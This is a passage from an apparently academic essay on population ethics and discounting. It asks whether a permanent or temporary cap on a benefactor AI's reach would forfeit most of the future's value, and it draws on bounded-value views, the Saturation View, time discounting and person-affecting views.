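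The usual objection to linear value is that it leads to *fanaticism*. However good a guaranteed outcome is, and however small a probability is, some other outcome is good enough that a chance of it at that probability is better. For example, common-sense utopia occupies one of the 10²² star systems within reach. On a linear view, a gamble with one chance in 100,000 of a near-best future, and extinction otherwise, is about 10¹⁷ times as good as a guarantee of that utopia. Avoiding fanaticism is the main motive for thinking that value has a ceiling.

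In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed how hard fanaticism is to avoid. Their example begins with a guaranteed, very good outcome, which can be traded for a 99.9 per cent chance of ten times as much welfare, with nothing otherwise. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one, which again multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as large, and the chance of getting it is about 2 in 10²². They call someone who accepts every trade *reckless*. Someone who stops along the way is *timid*, because she turns down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to say that every trade is an improvement but the final gamble is no better than the original guarantee, which means giving up the principle that if A is better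 than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Anyone who puts a ceiling on value is choosing to be timid, in the sense of eventually refusing a much larger prize because it carries slightly more risk. As an illustration, let *g* be the amount of good in a future, measured in common-sense utopias, and let its value be *g*/(1 + *g*). Common-sense utopia then has a value of 0.5, ten times as much good has a value of 0.91, and no future reaches 1. Suppose someone using this function starts with a guaranteed common-sense utopia and is offered a series of trades, each making the prize ten times as large but slightly riskier. They would accept three trades and refuse the fourth. After three trades the prize is worth 0.999, so the fourth would add only 0.0009 to its value, while the extra risk would lower the expected value by 0.001.

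Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) that it is better to be reckless, because the alternatives have even stranger results. If value has a ceiling, the worth of a gamble depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, and therefore on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. An archaeologist's discovery could then change whether we should hope for a risky attempt to settle the stars, even though nothing we do now affects the Egyptians. Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may rank two gambles one way while knowing that any discovery she could make would lead her to reverse the ranking.

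Even if fanaticism is intolerable, that is not enough to justify a cap on scale, because in the earlier examples an uncapped benefactor AI had an 80 per cent chance of securing the future. Someone could ignore every probability below one in a billion, value everything else linearly, and still find that a permanent cap loses nearly all the value. Or she could set a ceiling on value equal to that of a million flourishing galaxies, which rules out fanaticism but leaves a single solar system worth almost nothing by comparison. To defend the cap, she needs a ceiling on value so low that common-sense utopia nearly reaches it.

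### What the ceiling applies to

The most natural ceiling is on the value of the whole universe. But the universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe, and may contain a vast number of other civilisations. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that humanity's contribution would then be a tiny addition to a huge total, and that a smooth curve is almost straight over a tiny interval. Suppose that aliens already account for 10³⁰ units of good, and apply the same function to the total. Adding one common-sense utopia raises the value of the universe by about 10⁻⁶⁰, and adding 10²² of them raises it by about 10⁻³⁸, which is 10²² times as much. A permanent scale cap therefore loses the same share of what humanity could add as it would on a linear view, even though the value of the universe is bounded.

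The ceiling has to apply to the *difference* humanity makes, regardless of what exists elsewhere. It also has to be low, because a very high ceiling would again make the curve nearly straight over everything we could reach. If both conditions hold, a modest future can be nearly as good as the best one. Someone with this view would care little about distant galaxies, so she might trade them to someone with linear values, as "Choosing a cap under moral uncertainty" explains.

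Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate *stochastic dominance*, a basic rule about gambles. Suppose that distant aliens are equally likely to have 0 or 10 units of welfare, and that humanity can follow one of two plans. The steady plan adds 11 units either way, for a total of 11 or 21. The uneven plan adds 22 if the aliens have 0 and 1 if they have 10, for a total of 22 or 11. Both plans have an even chance of a total of 11, but the uneven plan's other possible total is 22 rather than 21, so it is plainly the better prospect. Yet if we apply *g*/(1 + *g*) to what humanity adds, the steady plan scores 0.92 on average and the uneven plan 0.73.

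A defender could answer that we are responsible only for what we add. That may be true, but it is a claim about responsibility, and it doesn't support the idea that the capped outcome is nearly as good as the uncapped one.

### Combining goods and bads

A large future would almost certainly contain some suffering as well as happiness, and a bounded theory can combine them in two ways. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the bounded function to the result. *Separate aggregation* applies the function to the goods and to the bads, and then subtracts. For example, let goods *g* count for *g*/(1 + *g*) and bads *b* for −*b*/(1 + *b*), where one unit of bads is a solar system of misery that exactly offsets one common-sense utopia.

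| Future | Goods | Bads | Separate score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia, no bads | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Common-sense utopia, a little misery | 1 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.497 |
| 10²² times as large, no bads | 10²² | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10²² times as large, one star system of bads | 10²² | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10²² times as large, a little misery everywhere | 10²² | 10²⁰ | 0 | 1 |

(The scores for the large futures are rounded.) On separate aggregation, a capped future with no bads ties with one 10²² times as large in which a single star system has gone wrong. A small proportion of misery hardly matters in common-sense utopia, but the same proportion across 10²² star systems cancels all the good there. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *fussy* if few of the futures we might get would achieve most of the best feasible value, and *easygoing* if many would. They classify separate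 aggregation as fussy because almost any suffering spoils a large future, and for the same reason the view is useful to someone defending a cap.

Joint aggregation is easygoing, but it supports a cap less than separate aggregation does. In the earlier safety example, a permanent cap had to keep about 84 per cent of the uncapped future's value to be worthwhile. On joint aggregation, common-sense utopia has only half the value of any larger future in the table, so the cap still fails. For the cap to be worthwhile, the capped civilisation would have to contain about 5.3 times as much good as common-sense utopia. On separate aggregation, the cap is easily worthwhile if the uncapped future would contain even one star system's worth of misery. But a defender of the cap then has to believe that a well-meaning AI with the resources of the reachable universe could not prevent that much misery.

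Each method has absurd implications. If a theory aggregates good and bad separately and limits how bad things can get, a small amount of good would justify adding any amount of misery to a world already full of it. If the theory has no such limit, a large future has to be almost perfectly free of suffering to be worth having. Under joint aggregation, if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness to make the whole as good as extinction, adding one common-sense utopia around one star would raise the future's score from 0 to 0.5. It is hard to believe that such a small change could make so much difference.

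Joint aggregation also has trouble with very bad futures. If there is no limit to how bad they can get, a small chance of a terrible future outweighs a large chance of a near-best one, and the theory may imply that extinction is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the only easygoing views are those that limit the difference humanity makes, set the limit low, and aggregate jointly, and they find these views implausible. Their case is strong against anyone who wants a tidy formula. But it doesn't refute the plain judgement that common-sense utopia would be more than half as good as anything else we could have, and people who make that judgement may prefer to do without a formula.

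### Average and variable-value theories in a large universe

A critic of premise 2 might reject the total view. On *average utilitarianism*, for example, the value of a world is the average welfare of the people in it. Suppose a capped civilisation would have 10¹¹ people with welfare 10, and an uncapped one 10²⁰ people with welfare 9. If nobody else had ever existed, the average utilitarian would prefer the cap. A *variable-value* theorist might agree. On this theory, extra lives make the world better, but by less and less as the population grows, so it resembles the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

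This defence ignores everybody who exists whether or not there is a cap: past people and animals, and any aliens. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that when this *background population* is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks options as a critical-level theory would, with the critical level set at the average welfare of the background. The reason is simple. If *N* individuals have an average welfare of *c*, and we add *n* people with welfare *w*, the average rises by

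*n*(*w* − *c*) / (*N* + *n*).

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is almost exactly *n*(*w* − *c*)/*N*. Doubling the number of new people doubles the improvement, just as it would on an additive theory.

Suppose the background population has an average welfare of 5. A formula in Tarsney and Thomas's working paper (2020) implies that, in this example, an average utilitarian prefers the uncapped civilisation if the background contains more than 25 billion individuals. With a background of a trillion, the capped civilisation raises the average by about 0.45 and the uncapped one raises it by about 4. The difference is not astronomical, because the uncapped population is still far larger than the background. With a background of 10³⁰, the uncapped civilisation does 800 million times as much good as the capped one, just as it would on the critical-level theory.

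At any time in recent history the Earth has held trillions of vertebrates, and Tarsney and Thomas point out that our biosphere may be one of many. In the published version of their paper, they argue that the real background population is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and plausibly orders of magnitude larger than the entire population of the part of the universe we can still affect. The astronomical version of the objection depends on the second claim, which is much less certain than the first.

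The background population's welfare matters as much as its size. If most of that population is wild animals whose lives are barely worth living, the critical level is close to zero, and nearly any happy civilisation should be as large as possible. If most of it is aliens with welfare 20, every human life in the example lowers the average, and the uncapped civilisation does about a billion times as much harm as the capped one. An average utilitarian therefore needs a view about life on other planets to tell whether she should oppose the cap.

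Variable-value theories give the same result, although Tarsney and Thomas can't say in general how large the background population has to be for this to happen. Several theories that penalize inequality become prioritarian, and so additive, in the same way. One theory they consider behaves differently. It ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person less weight than the one below, with the weights shrinking towards zero. Adding an excellent life pushes everyone above it further up the ranking, which reduces their weight. If enough people have lives slightly better than the added one, the addition makes the world worse. Tarsney and Thomas reject this as crazy, but a defender of caps who used the theory would have to accept it.

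Rejecting the total view is therefore not a sufficient defence. The critic needs a theory that leaves out the background population. She could put a low ceiling on the difference humanity makes, but then she has to deal with the conflict with stochastic dominance. She could also average over future people only. Tarsney and Thomas admit that such theories challenge their argument.

### The Saturation View

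MacAskill and Tarsney developed another alternative to the total view, which MacAskill presents in Forethought's draft paper *The Saturation View* (2026). The paper begins with two imaginary worlds, Variety and Homogeneity. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent but very different lives. In Homogeneity, the same number of people are all exact copies of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, but most theories of value imply that Homogeneity is.

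If everyone in Variety were raised to the welfare of its best-off member while their lives stayed distinct, the result would be an improvement, since some people would gain and nobody would lose. This new world would have the same number of people at each welfare level as Homogeneity. On any theory where only welfare levels matter, the two are therefore equally good, so Homogeneity is better than Variety. An AI that maximized value on such a theory would find the kind of mind that produced the most welfare per unit of energy and copy it everywhere.

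On the Saturation View, every possible kind of experience has a place on a map, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience casts light on its own place and a small area around it, in proportion to its welfare. As more light falls on a place, its brightness rises ever more slowly towards a limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of its map, minus a similar total for bad experiences. Forethought gives a toy version with nine squares, in which light *x* produces brightness *x*/(1 + *x*). One kind of experience can light at most six squares, so the value of a world of copies stays below 6 however many there are, while the value of a varied population can approach 9.

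Because the view sets an upper limit on total value, it avoids fanaticism. It also gives a reason to stop accepting the trades in Beckstead and Thomas's paradox, each of which offers a much larger payoff at slightly lower odds. At some point, the only way to multiply welfare by ten would be to add experiences almost exactly like those that already exist in abundance.

In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill responds to a reader who thought that copies would be worthless on this view. He says that the second copy of a happy life adds almost as much value as the first, and that the value of each new copy falls only slowly. Elliott Thornley objected that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. MacAskill accepts this, and says that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake has to accept similar cases.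 He adds that most of us wouldn't want to relive our single best moment for ever, even if we never got bored, so we shouldn't want the same for the universe. That comparison is open to doubt, because someone who gives up reliving a perfect moment gets other moments in exchange, whereas the people who are worse off in Variety get nothing, unless we accept MacAskill's suggestion that, morally speaking, we are all living one life.

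Another reader worried that the view might favour inequality by giving extra resources to a wealthy tycoon, because such lives are rare and medium-good lives are common. MacAskill agrees that this can happen, but only when the tycoon's life adds a different kind of experience, since extra welfare alone doesn't make a life different in kind.

Suffering is harder to deal with. If bad experiences saturate in the same way as good ones, one more torture barely worsens a world that already contains enough similar tortures, even though it is just as bad for the victim. If they don't saturate, fanaticism returns, because a tiny chance of sufficiently widespread suffering could outweigh a near-certain utopia. In Forethought's draft, MacAskill calls the problem of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view, though he thinks every alternative has implications about as bad.

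Finally, the view makes the value of human lives depend on whether distant aliens have similar lives. If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times, and it seems that nothing we do could add value. Forethought's draft proposes fixing this by letting each extra good life add an infinitesimal amount of value. We could then compare a capped future with an uncapped one, but value would be linear again. On the toy curve, the infinitesimal gain is proportional to the welfare we add.

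### What a small but varied civilisation would lose

A cap might do well on the nine-square map. A small population varied enough to bring every square to a brightness of 0.75 would score 6.75, which is three-quarters of the maximum and more than any number of copies of one kind could score.

The version MacAskill prefers has a far larger map, and repetition begins to matter much later. Forethought's draft suggests that a near-perfect world would need trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience (taken here as 10²⁴), and considers the possibility that one kind would take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies (taken here as 10³⁶) to get more than halfway to its limit. If common-sense utopia lasted a billion years and people lived for a century, it would contain 10¹⁸ lives. With Bostrom's estimate of 10²⁵ simulated minds for each star, 10²² stars could support 10⁵⁴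 lives over the same period. Spread evenly over the map, that is 10³⁰ lives of each kind, a millionth of the number needed to get halfway. Hardly any value would be lost to repetition even in the largest future, and a permanent scale cap would keep about 10⁻³⁶ of that future's value, just as on the total view.

MacAskill leans towards counting experiences instead of lives. If each person has a new experience every second, the larger civilisation can fill the map, but the capped one still has only about 3 × 10⁻³³ of the value. Variety within the capped population makes no difference at this scale, because 10¹⁸ lives are too few for repetition to matter, even if they are all identical. An uncapped AI that filled the universe with copies of a single life would leave nearly all of the map empty, but on the same figures it would still achieve about 10¹⁸ times as much value as common-sense utopia.

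The Saturation View has clearer implications for limits on what kinds of mind may exist. MacAskill suggests that a future with a wide range of joyful human and human-inspired lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value, because it would leave out forms of experience alien to us. A permanent cap that let civilisation spread but restricted it to humanlike minds could therefore forfeit most of that value. The opposite danger is that an AI gives each person the best life available and everyone ends up with much the same one. MacAskill points out that people who value variety might all prefer to coordinate on living differently, and a benefactor AI could help them do so without capping how well off they become.

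## Whether later benefits count for less

Nearly all the value in Bostrom's calculations lies far in the future, much of it millions of years away. Under Premise 3, a good life then counts as much as an equally good life now. Giving future lives less weight can very quickly shrink the loss from a permanent cap, but it also makes waiting worse.

### Kinds of discounting

Economists usually value a future by adding up the welfare of everyone alive at each time, multiplying each total by a weight for that time, and summing the results. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for climate change*, points out that this method doesn't require discounting, because the weight can be 1 at every time. Under Premise 3, it should be 1. *Pure time discounting* gives a benefit less weight the later it comes, simply because it comes later. At a constant rate of 1 per cent a year, we divide the weight by 1.01 for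 each year of delay.

Uncertainty is another reason to give later benefits less weight. A cure planned for 2100 might have only a 70 per cent chance of working, which lowers its expected value. But a cure with the same odds tomorrow would lose the same share of its value, and premise 5 already accounts for this uncertainty.

Economists also discount because they expect people to get richer, and an extra thousand pounds does less for someone who has plenty. The *Ramsey formula*, named after the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey, combines this with pure time discounting:

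*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate for consumption, *δ* is the pure time discount rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and *η* is 1.5, economists discount later consumption by 3 per cent a year even when *δ* is zero. But this reasoning applies to goods, whereas Bostrom counts lives, and a happy life isn't worth less because the person living it is rich. A strict welfare cap might also stop consumption from growing, which would change *r*, so nobody can fix *r* first and then use it to judge the cap. Greaves notes that the standard framework is designed for small changes, and a cap would be a very large change.

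Finally, humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefit. The economist Nicholas Stern used a pure time discount rate of 0.1 per cent a year in his 2006 review of climate change, solely to represent the risk of extinction. William Nordhaus, his best-known critic, used 1.5 per cent. In *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, Mogensen (2022) attributes their dispute over how fast to cut emissions mainly to their views on discounting. A risk of extinction limits how much future we can expect, as Thorstad argues, but it gives us no reason to care less about the people who do get to live.

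### The effect of a constant rate

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit 1,000 years away has about 1/21,000 of the weight of the same benefit today. After about 8,800 years, 10³⁸ lives (the number of simulated minds in Bostrom's supercluster) count for no more than one life now.

Growth can't offset a discount rate of 1 per cent a year. Because nothing travels faster than light, the volume a civilisation has settled can grow no faster than the cube of time. If value is proportional to volume, the discounted value of year *t* is proportional to *t*³/1.01*ᵗ*, which peaks near year 300 and then falls. About 99 per cent of the total comes in the first 1,000 years, so the cosmic future that Bostrom describes adds almost nothing.

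A permanent scale cap might still fail, because fast ships could reach many stars within those 1,000 years. Our part of the galaxy has roughly one star for every 300 cubic light-years. If ships left today at close to the speed of light, and each star they reached immediately became another common-sense utopia, the uncapped civilisation would have tens of thousands of times the discounted value of one that stayed in the solar system. At a hundredth of the speed of light, ships would take more than 400 years to reach even the nearest star. A capped civilisation would then keep over 90 per cent of the discounted value, enough to pass the 84 per cent test in the earlier example.

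For a temporary cap or a speed cap, discounting has the opposite effect. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, delaying an endless stream of benefits by ten years divides its value by 1.01¹⁰, a loss of about 9.5 per cent, whether the stream is steady or growing. Without discounting, losing ten years of a steady billion-year stream removes one part in 100 million of its value. The table gives figures for several rates, assuming a steady stream and no value during the delay. The last column shows the length of delay that would cancel the gain from raising humanity's chance of success from 80 to 81 per cent.

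| Rate of pure discounting | Value of a billion-year stream, in years at full weight | Loss from a ten-year delay | Delay that cancels one percentage point of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 12 million years |
| 0.1% a year | 1,000 | 1% | 12 years |
| 1% a year | 100 | 9.5% | 15 months |
| 1.5% a year | 67 | 14% | 10 months |

A 100-year cap, which looked so cheap before, loses 63 per cent of the discounted value at a rate of 1 per cent. Even if it raised the chance of success from 80 per cent to certainty, it wouldn't be worthwhile, because the longest delay that could pay for itself is about 22 years. Real caps would do better than this, since life under a cap is worth something. If a speed cap halved the value of life for ten years, it would lose about 4.7 per cent. That is still a large loss, and someone who uses discounting to defend a permanent scale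 cap has to accept it when judging a speed cap. (Discount rates also change the best launch date in Bostrom's 2026 models, as "What a cap would cost people already alive" explains.)

### Why most philosophers reject pure discounting

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that from an impartial point of view, the time at which someone lives doesn't affect the value of her happiness. Ramsey called pure discounting "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weakness of imagination. Non-utilitarians have rejected it too. John Rawls, utilitarianism's most prominent critic in the last century, found no grounds for it, and the political philosopher Simon Caney argues that a person's date of birth doesn't make her less deserving or less in need.

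A constant discount rate also leads to absurd conclusions about people in the far future. At 1 per cent a year, saving one person today is better than saving a billion people 2,100 years from now. A Roman of the late Republic who used the same rate would have preferred saving ten neighbours to saving everyone alive today.

In a 1992 essay, Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit argue against using a social discount rate to stand in for things that change over time, such as wealth or kinship. If wealth matters, we should take account of it directly, because some people in the future may be poor. Tarsney's *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change* (2017) argues similarly that, for climate policy, a discount rate approximates the concerns behind it so badly that economists should replace it. The same reasoning applies to caps. If settlers around other stars would be rich, or might never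 exist, the calculation should account for those facts directly.

Discounting looks more reasonable within a single life. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) considers someone who wants the Knicks, a New York basketball team, to do well in 2022 more than in 2030. That preference may be irrational, but so is caring about the Knicks at all, and a utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences has to count it. No single person has such a preference between the welfare of different generations, so this defence of discounting doesn't extend to the distant future. It does give extra weight to a living patient's wish to be cured now, which strengthens the case against a speed cap on medicine.

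### Special concern for people near us

We may care more about some people than others without thinking that the others matter less. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't expect other people to care most about her. He suggests that generations may be partial in a similar way, with strong reasons to favour their children, weaker reasons to favour their grandchildren, and so on. He calls this view *discounting for kinship*.

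One difficulty is that most future people won't be descended from any given person alive today. Mogensen answers with a case where two parents can save two of three drowning people, but only by working together. Each has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. Neither parent has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, yet together they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, everyone alive today might together have more reason to help the next generation than later ones. Mogensen applies this to problems that need international cooperation, including risks from AI. A decision to limit the good an AI does for everyone would presumably be one of these problems.

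Kinship can't justify a constant discount rate, though. It adds to the concern we owe everyone, and that ordinary concern remains after the extra has faded, so we shouldn't care less about our distant descendants than about strangers alive now. At 1.5 per cent a year, people 500 years away would have a weight of 1/1,710, which would be justified only if we should value one of ourselves at least as much as 1,710 living strangers. For people 1,000 years away, the number of strangers would be about three million. Mogensen finds even 1,710 excessive, and thinks it plausible that the weight should never fall below 1/500.

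Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, defends a bolder view, that closeness in time strengthens some duties even without kinship. He imagines someone who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in 70 years. Many of the people he has asked would stop the earlier one. A discount rate of about 0.26 per cent a year is enough to justify that choice, so the choice gives little support to a rate of 1 per cent. Some people may also choose the earlier missile because most of the 6,000 have not been born yet, a reason the next section discusses.

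Surveys are no clearer. Lloyd discusses a 2003 study by Shane Frederick in which 64 per cent of respondents said a death from pollution in 100 years was as bad as one next year. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to be as good as saving 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies an annual discount rate of about 1.2 per cent. Frederick warned that the question may lead people to think they ought to discount.

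Lloyd thinks the duty arises because two people who live close together in time can influence much the same region of the future, and sharing this region creates a special obligation, as friendship does. But he also accepts a general duty to save anyone at all, so the weight has to level off above zero on his view too.

Even if Lloyd and Mogensen are right, later lives may be as good as earlier ones. Lloyd's claim is about duties, and he says that someone can accept it and still agree that a death in 100 years is as bad as a death now. Mogensen thinks that morality permits most of our partiality but doesn't require it, as when parents buy their child an expensive present instead of giving to charity. These arguments therefore bear more on premise 6, about what we ought to do, than on premise 3.

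### Excessive sacrifice and infinite futures

The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on seemingly plausible assumptions, giving later welfare its full weight would require us to save over two-thirds of our income for future people. Greaves observes that this is harder to accept than utilitarian demands to help the poor, since the beneficiaries would be richer than we are. Some economists reply that Arrow's model puts too much value on extra consumption by rich people, or assumes too little technical progress. Cowen and Parfit reply that later welfare can matter as much as present welfare even if we have no duty to maximize the total.

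Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a benefactor AI could leave people all of that sunlight and use the rest elsewhere. People now alive would sacrifice more by waiting for the AI's help. If later benefits are not discounted, even a small gain in safety can justify a delay so long that all of them die without cures the AI could have provided. Arrow's worry about present sacrifice therefore counts more strongly against a long temporary cap than against having no cap.

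Another argument for discounting is that it can help us compare futures that never end. If a civilisation lasts for ever, its undiscounted value may be infinite with or without a cap, and then we can't use the totals to decide which is better. Discounting at any positive rate makes the total finite, so long as there is a limit to how much welfare each period can contain. Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond also proved in the 1960s that treating all times equally conflicts with other attractive conditions on how to rank endless streams of welfare.

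Greaves lists several replies. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed that the conflict disappears if we relax a technical condition about continuity. Another reply is that humanity will presumably die out one day, so it seems perverse to base our ethics on a problem we will never face. Christian Gollier points out that we can often see that one stream improves on another even when no stream is the best. For example, if an uncapped civilisation is better off every year than a capped one, we don't need the totals to compare them. Partha Dasgupta's reply, which matters most here, is that any positive discount rate will do, however small. At 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, a billion years of discounting would make no noticeable difference.

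Bostrom concedes in a footnote that utilitarians may have to compromise on their refusal to discount later benefits, because our actions could affect infinitely many people. But if infinitely many people are alive at the same time, discounting for time won't make their total welfare finite.

### How much discounting Bostrom's argument can bear

Bostrom says that his conclusion would survive "some degree" of discounting, without saying how much or what kind. If the rate is constant, it must be extremely low for one percentage point of safety to be worth over 10 million years of delay, as he claims. For a steady stream of benefits lasting a billion years, the break-even delay falls from 12 million years to about 8 million at a rate of one part in a billion a year, and to about 12,000 years at one part in a million. At 0.1 per cent a year, a percentage point of safety is still worth 12 years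 of delay, so a weaker form of his conclusion survives, since he had delays of only years or decades in mind. But at that rate the slightest gain in safety no longer outweighs every delay we could cause.

Discounting weakens Bostrom's argument much less if the weight on later benefits eventually levels off. Suppose the weight falls by 1.5 per cent a year until it reaches Mogensen's figure of 1/500, after about 417 years, and then stays there. A steady billion-year stream of benefits is then worth about two million years at full weight, and the first 417 years supply only 67 of them. A ten-year delay loses about 5 parts in a million, and one percentage point of safety is still worth a delay of about 12 million years. The objection to a permanent cap on scale also survives, because a minimum weight of 1/500 can reduce the loss by a factor of 500 at most, whereas a cap at the edge of the solar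 system would keep only 10⁻²⁰ of the reachable power.

The rate may also decline without the weight ever levelling off. If a benefit *t* years away has a weight of 100/(100 + *t*), the rate is 1 per cent now, 0.5 per cent in a century, and about 0.1 per cent in 900 years. A steady billion-year stream is then worth only about 1,600 years at full weight, and one percentage point of safety is worth only 22 years of delay. But if the amount of good grows with the cube of time, it grows much faster than the weight falls, and all but about a thousandth of the discounted value comes after the first tenth of the period. So under a declining rate, Bostrom's conclusion can depend on civilisation continuing to expand.

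Declining discount rates create a problem for temporary caps, because people today may want a future pause that the people living through it would want to cancel. Using the same formula, suppose that a pause in 100 years would make people then lose 10 units of welfare and bring 14 units 50 years later. Today, the loss has a weight of 1/2 and the benefit a weight of 2/5, so the benefit counts for 5.6 and the loss for 5. When the pause is due, the loss has its full weight and the benefit a weight of 2/3, so the benefit counts for 9.3 and the loss for 10.

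Mogensen doesn't think this is irrational, because a society's members change and so do their loyalties. Lloyd accepts it even for one person. He imagines a man who sets up a charity to support a museum of ancient Mesopotamia for the sake of his wife, an archaeologist. The man knows that she will die and that he will marry a cancer researcher, to whom he will then owe more. So he now has some reason to write a charter he can't change later. By the same reasoning, people who discount at a declining rate may have some reason to make a temporary cap hard for their successors to lift. That would also make the cap more likely to become permanent.

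## Whether people who would never exist lose anything

A permanent scale cap would prevent most of the people in Bostrom's calculation from ever existing, rather than make their lives shorter or poorer. Premise 4 counts their absence as a loss, but even someone who gives every future life its full weight may wonder who bears that loss.

Suppose a benefactor AI permanently keeps humanity at ten billion people, all with good lives, when it could support a trillion. The ten billion are already alive and will do equally well with or without the cap. (This leaves later generations aside for now.) The only difference is that another 990 billion people, whose lives would have been just as good, never exist. On the total view, the cap loses 99 per cent of the possible value.

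Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, retells an old Yiddish joke. One man says that life is so terrible it would be better never to have been born, and another answers that not one person in ten thousand is so lucky. The joke works because people who never exist have no luck, good or bad, so the 990 billion seem to lose nothing. But Frick accepts Jeff McMahan's point that if the good in someone's life outweighs the bad, coming into existence was good for her, even though never existing would not have been bad for her. Premise 4 could therefore still be true, because we have reason to give people what is good for them, and perhaps that includes existence.

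### Whose welfare counts

Many person-affecting views avoid that conclusion by restricting whose welfare counts. *Presentists* count only people alive when we choose. *Necessitarians* count everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including people not yet born. *Actualists* count everyone who ever actually lives, a group that may depend on what we choose.

All three views permit the AI to impose the cap. For presentists and necessitarians, the 990 billion people never count. For actualists, they don't count if the cap prevents them from existing. But if the AI doesn't impose the cap, those people become actual, their good lives count, and imposing it would have been wrong. Actualism therefore permits whichever choice the AI makes, so it can't guide the decision.

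The views are less plausible if the 990 billion would be miserable. Presentism and the plain form of necessitarianism give no reason, on those people's behalf, against creating them. A repaired version of necessitarianism, which Ben Bradley discusses without endorsing, counts happiness only for people who will exist anyway but counts misery for everybody. Actualism does forbid creating miserable people, but Frick shows that it can give advice that is impossible to follow. Suppose the AI has to create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Under actualism, only the suffering of the person it creates counts, so whichever one it creates, it should have created the other.

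Melinda Roberts holds that people who never exist do lose something, but that a loss matters morally only if the person who suffers it exists at some time. On her view, the cap deprives 990 billion people of good lives, and this doesn't matter morally. Frick objects that the only reason she gives for treating losses this way is that it produces the answer she wanted.

### The procreation asymmetry

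In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the appeal of such views: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The *procreation asymmetry*, a more exact version of his slogan, is the claim that we have a strong moral reason not to have a child whose life would foreseeably be miserable, but no moral reason to have a child just because her life would be good.

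Ordinary practice seems to fit the idea that adding people to the world is ethically neutral. Frick quotes John Broome, who argued against this idea for years while still finding it attractive. Broome observes that when people make a road safer, the welfare of those they save is generally small compared with that of all the descendants the survivors will have, yet nobody counts the descendants when working out what the safer road is worth.

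It is hard to explain why a child's future misery should count against creating her if her future happiness doesn't count in favour. Frick's explanation begins with promises. You have a reason not to make a promise you will be unable to keep, but no reason to make one just because you could keep it. Similarly, a climber without an oxygen mask has a reason to stay off Everest, but owning a mask is no reason to climb it. Making the promise or climbing the mountain gives you a standard to meet, and being unable to meet it is a reason not to start, while being able to meet it is no reason to start.

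According to Frick, we have a reason to ensure that, *if* we create someone, her life is at least worth living. We can comply by giving her a good life or by not creating her. The reason covers the whole conditional, so it applies before we create anyone. If it applied only afterwards, it could not count against creating a person whose misery nobody could relieve.

Frick bases this on the idea that welfare matters because people matter, not the other way round. Someone who never exists has no moral status, so we cannot regret the missing happiness for anyone's sake. He thinks justice works the same way. We ought to treat one another justly, but it would be absurd to create extra people so that there could be more justice. On his account, the AI must ensure that anyone it creates has a decent life, but it has no reason to create the 990 billion for their own sake.

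Aaron (2022) argues that the analogies fail, and that Frick's conclusion does not follow from the idea that we should help people for their own sakes. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the EA Forum, makes the related objection that Frick fails to distinguish reasons that concern a particular individual from reasons that apply only if she exists. A couple might want a child partly for the sake of the life she would have, and they aren't obviously confused. The comparison with promises also seems weak. Keeping a promise is good largely because you let nobody down, which you could also achieve by promising nothing, but a good life is more than the absence of a wrong to the person who lives it. Bykvist and Campbell (2025) criticize Frick's theory in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, but consider it more plausible than earlier attempts.

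### People born under a welfare cap

Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem* is the best-known difficulty for person-affecting views. A woman can have a child now, who would be moderately happy, or wait and have a different child, who would be very happy. Waiting would be no worse for her, and almost everyone thinks she has a strong reason to wait. But if she doesn't, her choice isn't worse for her child, because he would not have existed if she had waited. Presentists, necessitarians and actualists can find nothing wrong with her decision not to wait.

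A permanent welfare cap raises the same problem on a vast scale. Bostrom points out in a footnote that any action with a significant effect on the future is very likely to change which sperm fertilize which eggs, and so which people come to exist. After a few generations, nobody alive would have existed without the cap. Suppose ten billion people then live at welfare level 6, and that without the cap ten billion other people would have lived at level 9. None of the people at level 6 is worse off because of the cap, since without it they would never have existed. If a decision can wrong people only by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, imposing the cap wrongs none of them.

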